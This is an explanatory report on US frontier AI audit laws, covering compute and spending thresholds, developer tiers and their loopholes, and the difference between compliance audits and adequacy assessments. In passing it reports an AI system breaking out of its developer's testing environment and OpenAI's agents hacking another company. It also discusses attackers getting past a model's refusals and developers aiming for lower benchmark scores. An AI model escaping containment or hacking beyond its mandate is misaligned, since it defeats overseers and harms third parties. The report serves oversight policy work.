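# Audit Requirements for the Most Capable AI Models and the Problem of Setting Capability Thresholds

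## What frontier AI audits are and how they entered the law

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditor looks at how the company handles the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. Illinois is so far the only US state that requires such audits, and the first ones are due in 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require them nationally. Both measures apply only to a few very large developers.

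### From training run to release

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To set the weights, the developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text, code and images through it, having it predict the next piece, and adjusting the weights a little after each batch to improve the predictions. In shorter rounds of training that follow, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks and teaches the model to refuse some requests. Training is usually measured by compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Several laws set a threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second about three years.

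Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can filter requests and cut off a customer who misuses the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. A company may also use a new model internally before giving outsiders access, which is why the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to explain how they decide on internal use as well as release.

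General training of this kind gives a model knowledge that people can use for good or harm. A vaccine researcher wants to know how a virus enters human cells, how to grow it in the laboratory and why a batch failed. Someone trying to turn the same virus into a weapon has many of the same questions, and the wording of a request does not prove which of them sent it. Similarly, finding a software flaw is the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it. If a developer removed this knowledge from the model, legitimate users would lose it too.

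Lawmakers have therefore written definitions that depend on how much a model adds to what is already available. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon counts toward "catastrophic risk" only if the help "is not publicly available". The risk must also be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

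### What makes a check an audit

Developers test their own models before release, and they know those models best. But they also profit from releasing a model and decide whether its test results are good enough for release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cites this conflict of interest and the wider range of expertise outsiders offer as reasons to involve them.

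Red teamers, who can be insiders or outsiders, are paid to try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to give instructions it should refuse to give. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that those people did not find one in the time they had.

Government testing in the United States has been voluntary. Developers who want it go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes as the federal government's testing ground for frontier AI models.

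An audit may draw on all of this work, but it ends in a judgment by an independent party, against a stated criterion, that other people can rely on. AI audits are often compared with financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the firms that stake their reputations on the corporate accounts they approve, and Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The comparison works better for independence than for method, because accountants have detailed rules for what a correct set of books looks like. For AI, Transparency Coalition finds only one generally recognized risk framework, a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor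 wants to measure.

The problems an auditor can catch depend on the criterion. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer does what its own safety framework promises, while in an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough. A developer that promises to test once a year whether its models can help someone make bioweapons, and does so, passes a compliance audit even if its models change so fast that a yearly test is close to worthless. Only an adequacy assessment would catch that problem. The FRONTIER Act provides for both but reserves adequacy assessments, which licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) carry out, for the very largest developers.

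### Coverage thresholds and capability thresholds

A coverage threshold determines whether a law applies to a company or a model. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or limits on release begin. The FRONTIER Act sets the coverage threshold for a model at 10^26 operations but contains no capability thresholds. Instead, Section 4 requires each large developer to identify its own "risk thresholds" and assess its models against them.

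Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that is excellent at writing fiction but useless at virology. The law covers that model even though it crosses no capability threshold for biological weapons. The law would not cover a general model trained with 10^25 operations and a great deal of biology data, even if it could walk a novice through a dangerous procedure.

Drafters use compute anyway because a company can count operations before testing a model, whereas it can measure ability only through testing. But relying on compute leads to errors in both directions. A threshold set too broadly burdens relatively benign models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns, and one set too narrowly misses dangerous models.

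### From company promises to state law

Companies wrote the first capability thresholds. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Both frameworks were voluntary, and each company could change its own at any time. Lawmakers later adopted the format. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with the European Union's AI Act and the companies' own commitments, describes "an emerging consensus" on requiring developers to implement and publish such frameworks.

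California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set penalties as high as 30 percent of a model's compute cost for repeat violations. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, does not require audits. It allows 15 days for incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026).

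*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this lighter design as a way of gathering evidence. Regulators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. California therefore has companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the power to check. This is a reasonable approach when regulators know too little to write detailed rules, but it depends on someone being able to do the checking.

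New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed with amendments on December 19. According to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the amendments brought it closer to the California law. The Act's duties begin in January 2027, and accounts differ on whether they include audits. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition* reports that developers must audit their precautions every year, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* calls the Illinois law the first to require third-party audits. Any audit New York requires is therefore presumably one that a company can run on itself.

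Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, went to the governor on June 26, 2026, and he has since signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the other two statutes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October comparison of all three, finds that the laws share a focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds an annual outside audit, starting in 2028. OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the company called the pattern a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the rule for the whole country.

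Mandatory audits require auditors, and states have begun working to increase and regulate their supply. Transparency Coalition lists two California measures from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing.

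### The federal proposals

The federal government first tried to stop state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop the laws in California, New York or Illinois, and in August 2026 KPMG still could not tell whether the federal government would challenge those three laws.

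*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a change in mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defense. At the start of June the president signed Executive Order 14409. It asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, according to Mitchell in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The review is voluntary, and *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing before release.

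In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which expanded the Illinois audit idea. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the draft would have required audits by IVOs twice a year and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it would not have let the federal government veto a model's release. The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

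The frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. Representative Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, cited an incident that same week in which a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). In August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By late November the sponsors were still rewriting the bill.

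It competes with other proposals. Mills notes that an American AI Security Act was introduced on September 18. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation and executive action in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, followed in November. None of these proposals is law, so Illinois still has the only binding audit duty.

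### Whether federal rules should displace state ones

Most of the fight over the FRONTIER Act concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Section 9 of the July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the section would also displace existing statutes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for minors and their rules on how people use AI.

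The argument for preempting state AI laws is that following one set of rules costs less than following fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is also weak evidence about frontier rules, because it covers state AI laws of every kind. It dates from November 2025, a year in which states passed 131 such laws, and only California then had a statute specifically on frontier safety. The three frontier laws that now exist are closely matched, so preempting them would remove little inconsistency, though they could diverge.

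Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that preemption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market of private assessors meant to replace state oversight would take years to build. The objection is partly right. Under the July text, developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework, so California's existing duty to publish one could lapse for months before the federal duty began. The gap in audits would be smaller than the objection implies, because the bill also sets a one-year deadline for the first compliance audit and Illinois's audits do not start until 2028. Adequacy assessments do depend on a new profession, but no state law would provide them in the meantime either.

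Specialists' opinions changed as the text changed. Bullock judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still "net-negative" because its preemption was so sweeping. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the same draft but praised the July bill's narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases carried.

On November 19 Trahan's office released a revised summary that turns the clause into "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. This largely resolves the complaint about a gap, but industry would lose much of what it wanted from a federal law, since developers might again face different duties in different states. The sponsors have not released the full revised text. They also have little time, because they would have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass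 before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

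## How the law picks out the few developers it covers

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act select developers in two steps. A company must first have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties then apply only to companies that are also large financially, which the states measure by revenue and the federal bill by revenue and spending together. The European Union's AI Act has no financial test, and its compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

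### Counting operations

Developers can estimate the compute of a training run with a simple rule. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. In many current models only some of the weights work on any one token, and only those active weights enter the sum. A model with 400 billion active weights and 40 trillion tokens of data needs about

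6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under the line. Another two trillion tokens would take it over.

The number of operations also roughly indicates what a training run costs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. Very few companies can afford that, which is much of the reason the threshold appeals to drafters who want to exempt everyone else.

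Under SB 53, whose definitions appear in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a developer must count the computing used for pretraining and for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training based on rewards). The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. A company that pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

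The FRONTIER Act also applies only to "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the bill, however much compute went into it.

### Adding revenue and spending

California's bill at first defined large developers by compute alone. In July 2025 a State Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By the time of a later Assembly analysis, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million and the bill had two levels of requirements. Developers that exceeded only the compute threshold would publish a high-level report on each model, and those that exceeded both would also publish a safety framework.

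Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company cannot avoid coverage by putting its model in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The total also includes sales unrelated to AI.

The FRONTIER Act's second money test, for "AI-related development expenditures", comes closer to measuring what a company is doing. The U.S. House text counts money paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company books it. It does not list running a finished model for customers. The test also includes spending on AI that is nowhere near the frontier, so a carmaker's self-driving program would count toward the total.

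| Law | Compute line for a model | Revenue test | AI spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in a year | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in a year | None |
| AI Act (European Union) | Above 10^25 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Above 10^26 | Over $50 million, or over $5 billion for the top tier, in 36 months | At least $1 billion, or at least $10 billion for the top tier, in 36 months |

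The European threshold also works differently from the American ones. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", but its provider can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The American laws give officials no such way to cover a model they consider dangerous if it was trained with too little compute to meet the threshold.

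### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bill sorts developers as follows, and it tests the money figures on the first day of each month, looking back over the preceding 36 months:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
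- A very large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

All three tiers require model reports and incident reports, the upper two also require a safety framework and a compliance audit, and only the top tier requires an adequacy assessment. These tiers date from July. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November update added a new category of catastrophic risk, but mentions no change to the tiers.

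Four invented developers show where the lines fall.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue in 36 months | AI spending in 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a start-up with a popular chatbot | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Birch, a research company with nothing on sale | 5 × 10^26 | $0 | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Cedar, a supermarket chain with a small AI laboratory | 1.5 × 10^26 | $200 billion | $600 million | Frontier developer only |
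| Dogwood, an established AI company | 2 × 10^26, for an older model; its strongest model took 6 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large |

Alder would face more requirements under the federal bill than under California law. It has earned $400 million in three years, so it cannot have earned $500 million in one, and it falls in the lower level of SB 53. A company with $600 million in sales last year but only $400 million of AI spending would face more requirements under California law.

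Birch has spent $2 billion more than the top tier's threshold and trained the largest model of the four, yet it falls into the bottom tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, identifies this loophole in the definition of a very large developer, noting that a venture could spend well over $10 billion before it has any revenue. The middle tier also has a revenue test, so Birch would not even have to publish a safety framework. The case is plausible because a well-funded laboratory that plans to use its models for its own research has no need to sell anything.

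The bill's spending test sensibly excludes Cedar from the closest scrutiny in the country, because Cedar is a supermarket chain that has trained a single model, just over the threshold.

Dogwood is the most awkward case. It is a very large frontier developer because it once trained a model above 10^26 operations, and the definition has no expiry date. But its framework must cover only "each frontier model", and its strongest model, at 6 × 10^25 operations, doesn't qualify. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also refers to harm from a frontier model, so an assessor would have no clear mandate to examine the strongest model either. Dogwood could include it voluntarily. If it did not, even a thorough and honest audit could leave out the company's strongest model. If Dogwood had never trained the older model, none of the three tiers would apply to it, whatever it earned or spent.

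### Anthropic's disclosure

There is reason to think that Dogwood already has real counterparts. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Many used considerably less. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

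Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has since clarified on X that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The figure can therefore be compared almost directly with the bill's definition. If it had covered only pretraining, reinforcement learning might have pushed many of the same models over the statutory line. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the line any of them was.

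The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in the same thread a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable 5 model and places Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below 10^26. For the Opus 4 series, Nesov suggests 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens of data per weight, which comes to about 7.3 × 10^25 by the six-operations rule. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov lowered the Opus figures to fit the disclosure, so they do not independently confirm it.

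If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under the bill and the three state laws. But the disclosure would take most of the company's 2026 releases out of the mandatory framework, including some that were good enough to advance the frontier. The rule would work as its drafters intended for the largest models but hardly at all for the models just behind them.

The threshold is also less exact than it looks, because the statutes count every operation as one, whatever its numerical precision. Chips run faster at lower precision. Nesov puts the gain from one common step down at twofold on older chips and 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newer Rubin. Two companies that run identical chips for the same number of weeks could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of two or four.

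The other detail is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used to train the model itself and does not mention the compute used to train the larger model. A company could train one enormous model, keep it for internal use, and sell a distilled version that has much of the larger model's ability but only a fraction of its counted compute. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, expressly covered some distilled models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such provision.

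### Why a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. From this they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given level of ability needs 10^26 operations today, the compute needed for it after *t* years is

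10^26 / 6^*t*.

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a frontier model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A developer could then reproduce it with around a thirty-sixth of the original compute, and no American law would apply to the result. The European threshold, which is ten times lower, would extend coverage by only about fifteen months, because a sixfold yearly gain takes that long to reach a factor of ten.

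The estimate is an average over general benchmarks, and the compute needed for a given level of ability in virology or hacking could fall faster or more slowly. Efficiency gains also don't empty the category at once, because companies use them to build better models at the same size or larger. Nesov estimates that the techniques Anthropic gained in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. On those numbers, matching the first Fable 5 model would still take about 10^26 operations, and the next large Claude model might use 1.5 × 10^27. The threshold would continue to cover the newest and largest models, while models that only match older levels of ability would come to fall below it.

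Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will have passed 10^25 (both are 90 percent intervals). It expects each year to add more models than the last. Kaplan's disclosure is a reason for some caution about these totals, because such forecasts start from public estimates of training compute. If those estimates have been too high for Anthropic, they may have been too high for other companies. The totals also count models rather than companies, and one company can release a dozen models in a year.

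Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of models it captures is much steadier, at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But to know whether the law applied to it, a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they mostly keep secret.

So as time passes, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable, and misses cheaper models with abilities that were remarkable when the legislature chose the number.

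### Only upward

The FRONTIER Act corrects only the first of these errors. Section 3(f) lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary has no power to lower any of them.

The text does not explain why the agency may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The most likely reason is concern that fixed thresholds would gradually cover more developers than intended. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models past SB 53's fixed threshold, bringing in developers that the legislature did not have in mind. The power to raise thresholds guards against this, and the bar on lowering them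 assures smaller companies that the agency cannot extend its reach to them without going back to Congress. The same arrangement makes sense for the money tests, because inflation causes a fixed dollar figure to cover smaller companies every year.

But the restriction is hard to reconcile with the instructions around it. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, and must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." If the Under Secretary concluded that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations now presents such a risk, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to set one. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 36 between two-year reviews.

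King, who supports the bill, proposes that Congress let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold. This is the easiest of the proposed amendments to defend, since it places no burden on developers until an official uses it, and any change would require notice, comment and a delay of at least 180 days. Limiting how far officials could lower the threshold without new legislation would address most of the worry that the law will gradually cover more developers.

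On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 and, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lower its threshold for covered models to 10^25. That would match the European threshold and cover many of the Claude models in Kaplan's disclosure, though perhaps not all, since many were well under 10^26. On the sixfold estimate, however, the change would only keep the threshold from becoming outdated for about fifteen more months.

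SB 53 already requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department can recommend broadening or narrowing them, but only the legislature can change them. Its recommendations must also align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the California law's purposes. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its present thresholds, they could therefore influence California's.

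### "And" or "or"

King's second amendment would classify a developer as very large if it passed either the revenue threshold or the spending threshold. The current text requires both.

That would bring Birch into the top tier, as intended. It would also bring in Cedar, whose grocery sales are forty times the revenue threshold, and subject its minor AI laboratory to the most demanding check in the bill. If Congress made the change only in the top tier, which is the one King discusses, Birch would count as a very large developer but not as a large one, because the middle tier would still require revenue of $50 million. Birch would then have to get an independent assessment of a safety framework that no provision required it to write.

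Using "or" in the middle tier too would close that gap but make the tier very broad. Any company that had trained one model above the threshold and had more than $50 million in revenue from any business over three years would need a framework and an annual audit.

A test of spending alone would do better than either version. Birch would join Dogwood in the top tier, Alder would stay in the middle one, and Cedar would stay at the bottom. Revenue tests are usually meant to spare companies that cannot afford compliance, and a company with $10 billion for AI development can afford an assessor. Another California bill from December 7, SB 27, comes close to this design. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Their paper, *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), describes its main test as more than $1 billion of spending on frontier research and development in the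 past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, plus at least one model above 10^25 operations.

### Selecting by capability

A law concerned with what models can do could test their capabilities directly. King's third proposal would treat a foundation model as a frontier model if it scored high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks, even if it was trained with little compute. The Commerce Department would choose and update the benchmarks. This test would have covered Dogwood's strongest model. It would also cover a distilled model and the general model from the previous section trained on a great deal of biology data.

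Benchmark scores come too late for planning, and the larger problem is that testing would burden the companies that narrow coverage is supposed to leave alone. If any model might qualify, every developer has to run the tests, or at least consider whether it should, to find out whether the law applies. Models also reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, after which a high score no longer distinguishes one strong model from another. This is partly why Ho and colleagues built their common scale. Finally, a developer whose model is close to the threshold would have a reason to aim for a lower score.

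Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It improves smoothly, whereas benchmark scores jump and then level off. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and hold back at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Because loss is measured on the raw pretrained model, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss also depends on the text used for the test, so a legal limit would need a common, secret test set. For now, loss suits a voluntary agreement among a few laboratories better than a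 statute.

Capability scores could still serve as a second way to decide which developers the law covers. Congress could require capability tests only for models above a lower compute floor, such as 10^25 operations, or only for developers that already meet a spending threshold. Alternatively, a government office could spare small developers the testing by doing it itself and designating the rare model that needs covering, much as the European Commission can.

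### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for a more thorough change in which the law would select companies by traits such as yearly spending on AI research and development, rather than by the compute of any single model.

Kaplan's disclosure strengthens their case considerably. A company with the money and staff to advance the frontier can do so with one giant training run or several smaller ones, and it can transfer ability between models by distillation. That choice depends on engineering and cost, so it makes little sense to base the company's safety duties on it.

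Much of the risk also arises before any release, or outside any particular model. Thieves might steal weights or training methods from a company with poor security. A company might use its models to speed up its own research. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act adds a new category for risk of this kind, recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more powerful successors. An inspector who looked at one finished model could easily miss whether that is happening and whether anyone is supervising it, because both depend on how the company runs its research.

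Legislators have begun to draft rules that apply to a whole company. SB 27 would limit how much of a covered company's compute could go to frontier research. A ballot measure proposed in California would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as entities that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet set thresholds of scale.

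A law that selects companies must also define which of their activities it covers. SB 53 was written for companies like OpenAI, but it did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Every large developer also has dozens of minor models that don't need audits, such as a spam filter or a tool that captions photographs, so the law needs a rule for distinguishing these from the models that matter.

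The most serious weakness of a company-based test is that it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. If the cost of compute for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that costs $140 million today will cost about $4 million in two years. A developer that spent $20 million in total could then have it and still fall below any plausible spending threshold. Compute thresholds would miss this developer too, so the objection does not favor the present laws over company-based ones, but neither can be the only safeguard once an ability becomes cheap. For some duties, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends a broader approach, in which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.

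The most useful fix for the existing regime is smaller. A law could select companies by spending, then require their frameworks to cover every frontier model and any other model of theirs that performs about as well. Dogwood's strongest model would be covered based on a comparison with its older one. This wouldn't require a new national benchmark, because the company already has both models and can test them side by side.

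### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can still be useful. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it as an initial filter, an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. More compute tends to produce more capable models when the methods are the same, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

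When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53, it must weigh whether a definition lets a company determine before training if the law will apply, whether it is simple, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. Compute thresholds do well on the first two criteria, which is why legislators keep returning to them. Unlike any capability test, a compute threshold lets a hospital that adapts an existing model, or a university group with a few hundred chips, see at once and without a lawyer that the law does not cover it, because it is nowhere near 10^26 operations.

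Its record on the third criterion is mixed. Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's compute were too high, so outsiders had been wrong about one of the most closely watched companies in the industry. They can be much surer about which companies are far below the threshold, because a company that has never had enough chips cannot have done the training. For companies near the threshold, outsiders need access to the developer's own records to verify the figure.

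A first filter also has to be loose enough for a second, more careful test to correct it, because nobody has a duty to examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A harmless model above the threshold just means some unnecessary paperwork for its developer and an audit that finds little to worry about. Europe's law roughly follows this approach. It sets a low threshold, lets developers argue that a model above it should be exempt, and lets officials add models below it. The American laws set a threshold ten times higher and give officials no way to cover models below it.

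## What auditors examine, what they may see and who pays them

The FRONTIER Act would require an annual compliance audit of every large frontier developer. Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment from a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The two checks would use many of the same documents but could produce opposite results.

### One promise, audited and assessed

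Elm, an invented developer in the bill's top tier, promises in its framework to have two biosecurity specialists test each frontier model before release. Each specialist will spend 40 hours trying to get weapon-making instructions out of the model, and Elm will hold it back if either succeeds.

Elm chooses and hires its compliance auditor, within limits set by the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor mainly assesses whether Elm has "substantially complied" with the framework, so the framework determines most of the audit's scope. The auditor must also assess Elm's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have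 the power to carry it out.

Most of the evidence on the 40-hour promise is paperwork. The auditor reads the specialists' contracts, time sheets and session logs, then interviews them and the manager who approved the release. The auditor should also compare the version they tested with the version customers received, since a developer may keep adjusting a model until the day it is released. If the evidence confirms that both specialists put in their hours, that neither got anything dangerous, and that Elm released the same model a week later, then Elm complied.

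The IVO assesses how much protection the same test gives. The two specialists know virology but have no experience getting around a model's refusals. The IVO brings in someone with that experience, who gets past the refusals in the sixth hour. Elm also lets business customers fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals, but the specialists tried only the standard chat version. Elm's staff had also been using the model for three months before anyone tested it. The IVO reports a material weakness and recommends that skilled attackers test every version Elm offers before internal use begins. Elm therefore fails the assessment, although it correctly passed its audit.

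A developer can also fail the audit while doing well on safety. If Elm had replaced the two specialists with a much tougher test but forgotten to update its framework, it would have made the model safer but still broken its promise. The bill allows for this by having the auditor explain each material deviation and the company's reasons for it.

The arrangement gives lawyers a reason to keep promises modest. Section 4 of the bill requires a large developer to comply with its framework, and violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. Promising 40 hours when 400 were needed would not count against a developer in the audit. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. For developers in the middle tier, which have no IVO, those requirements would be the main limit on weak promises.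 Their value depends on how specific they are. For example, a rule that a framework must "address biological risk" would still allow Elm's 40 hours.

### What the auditor may see

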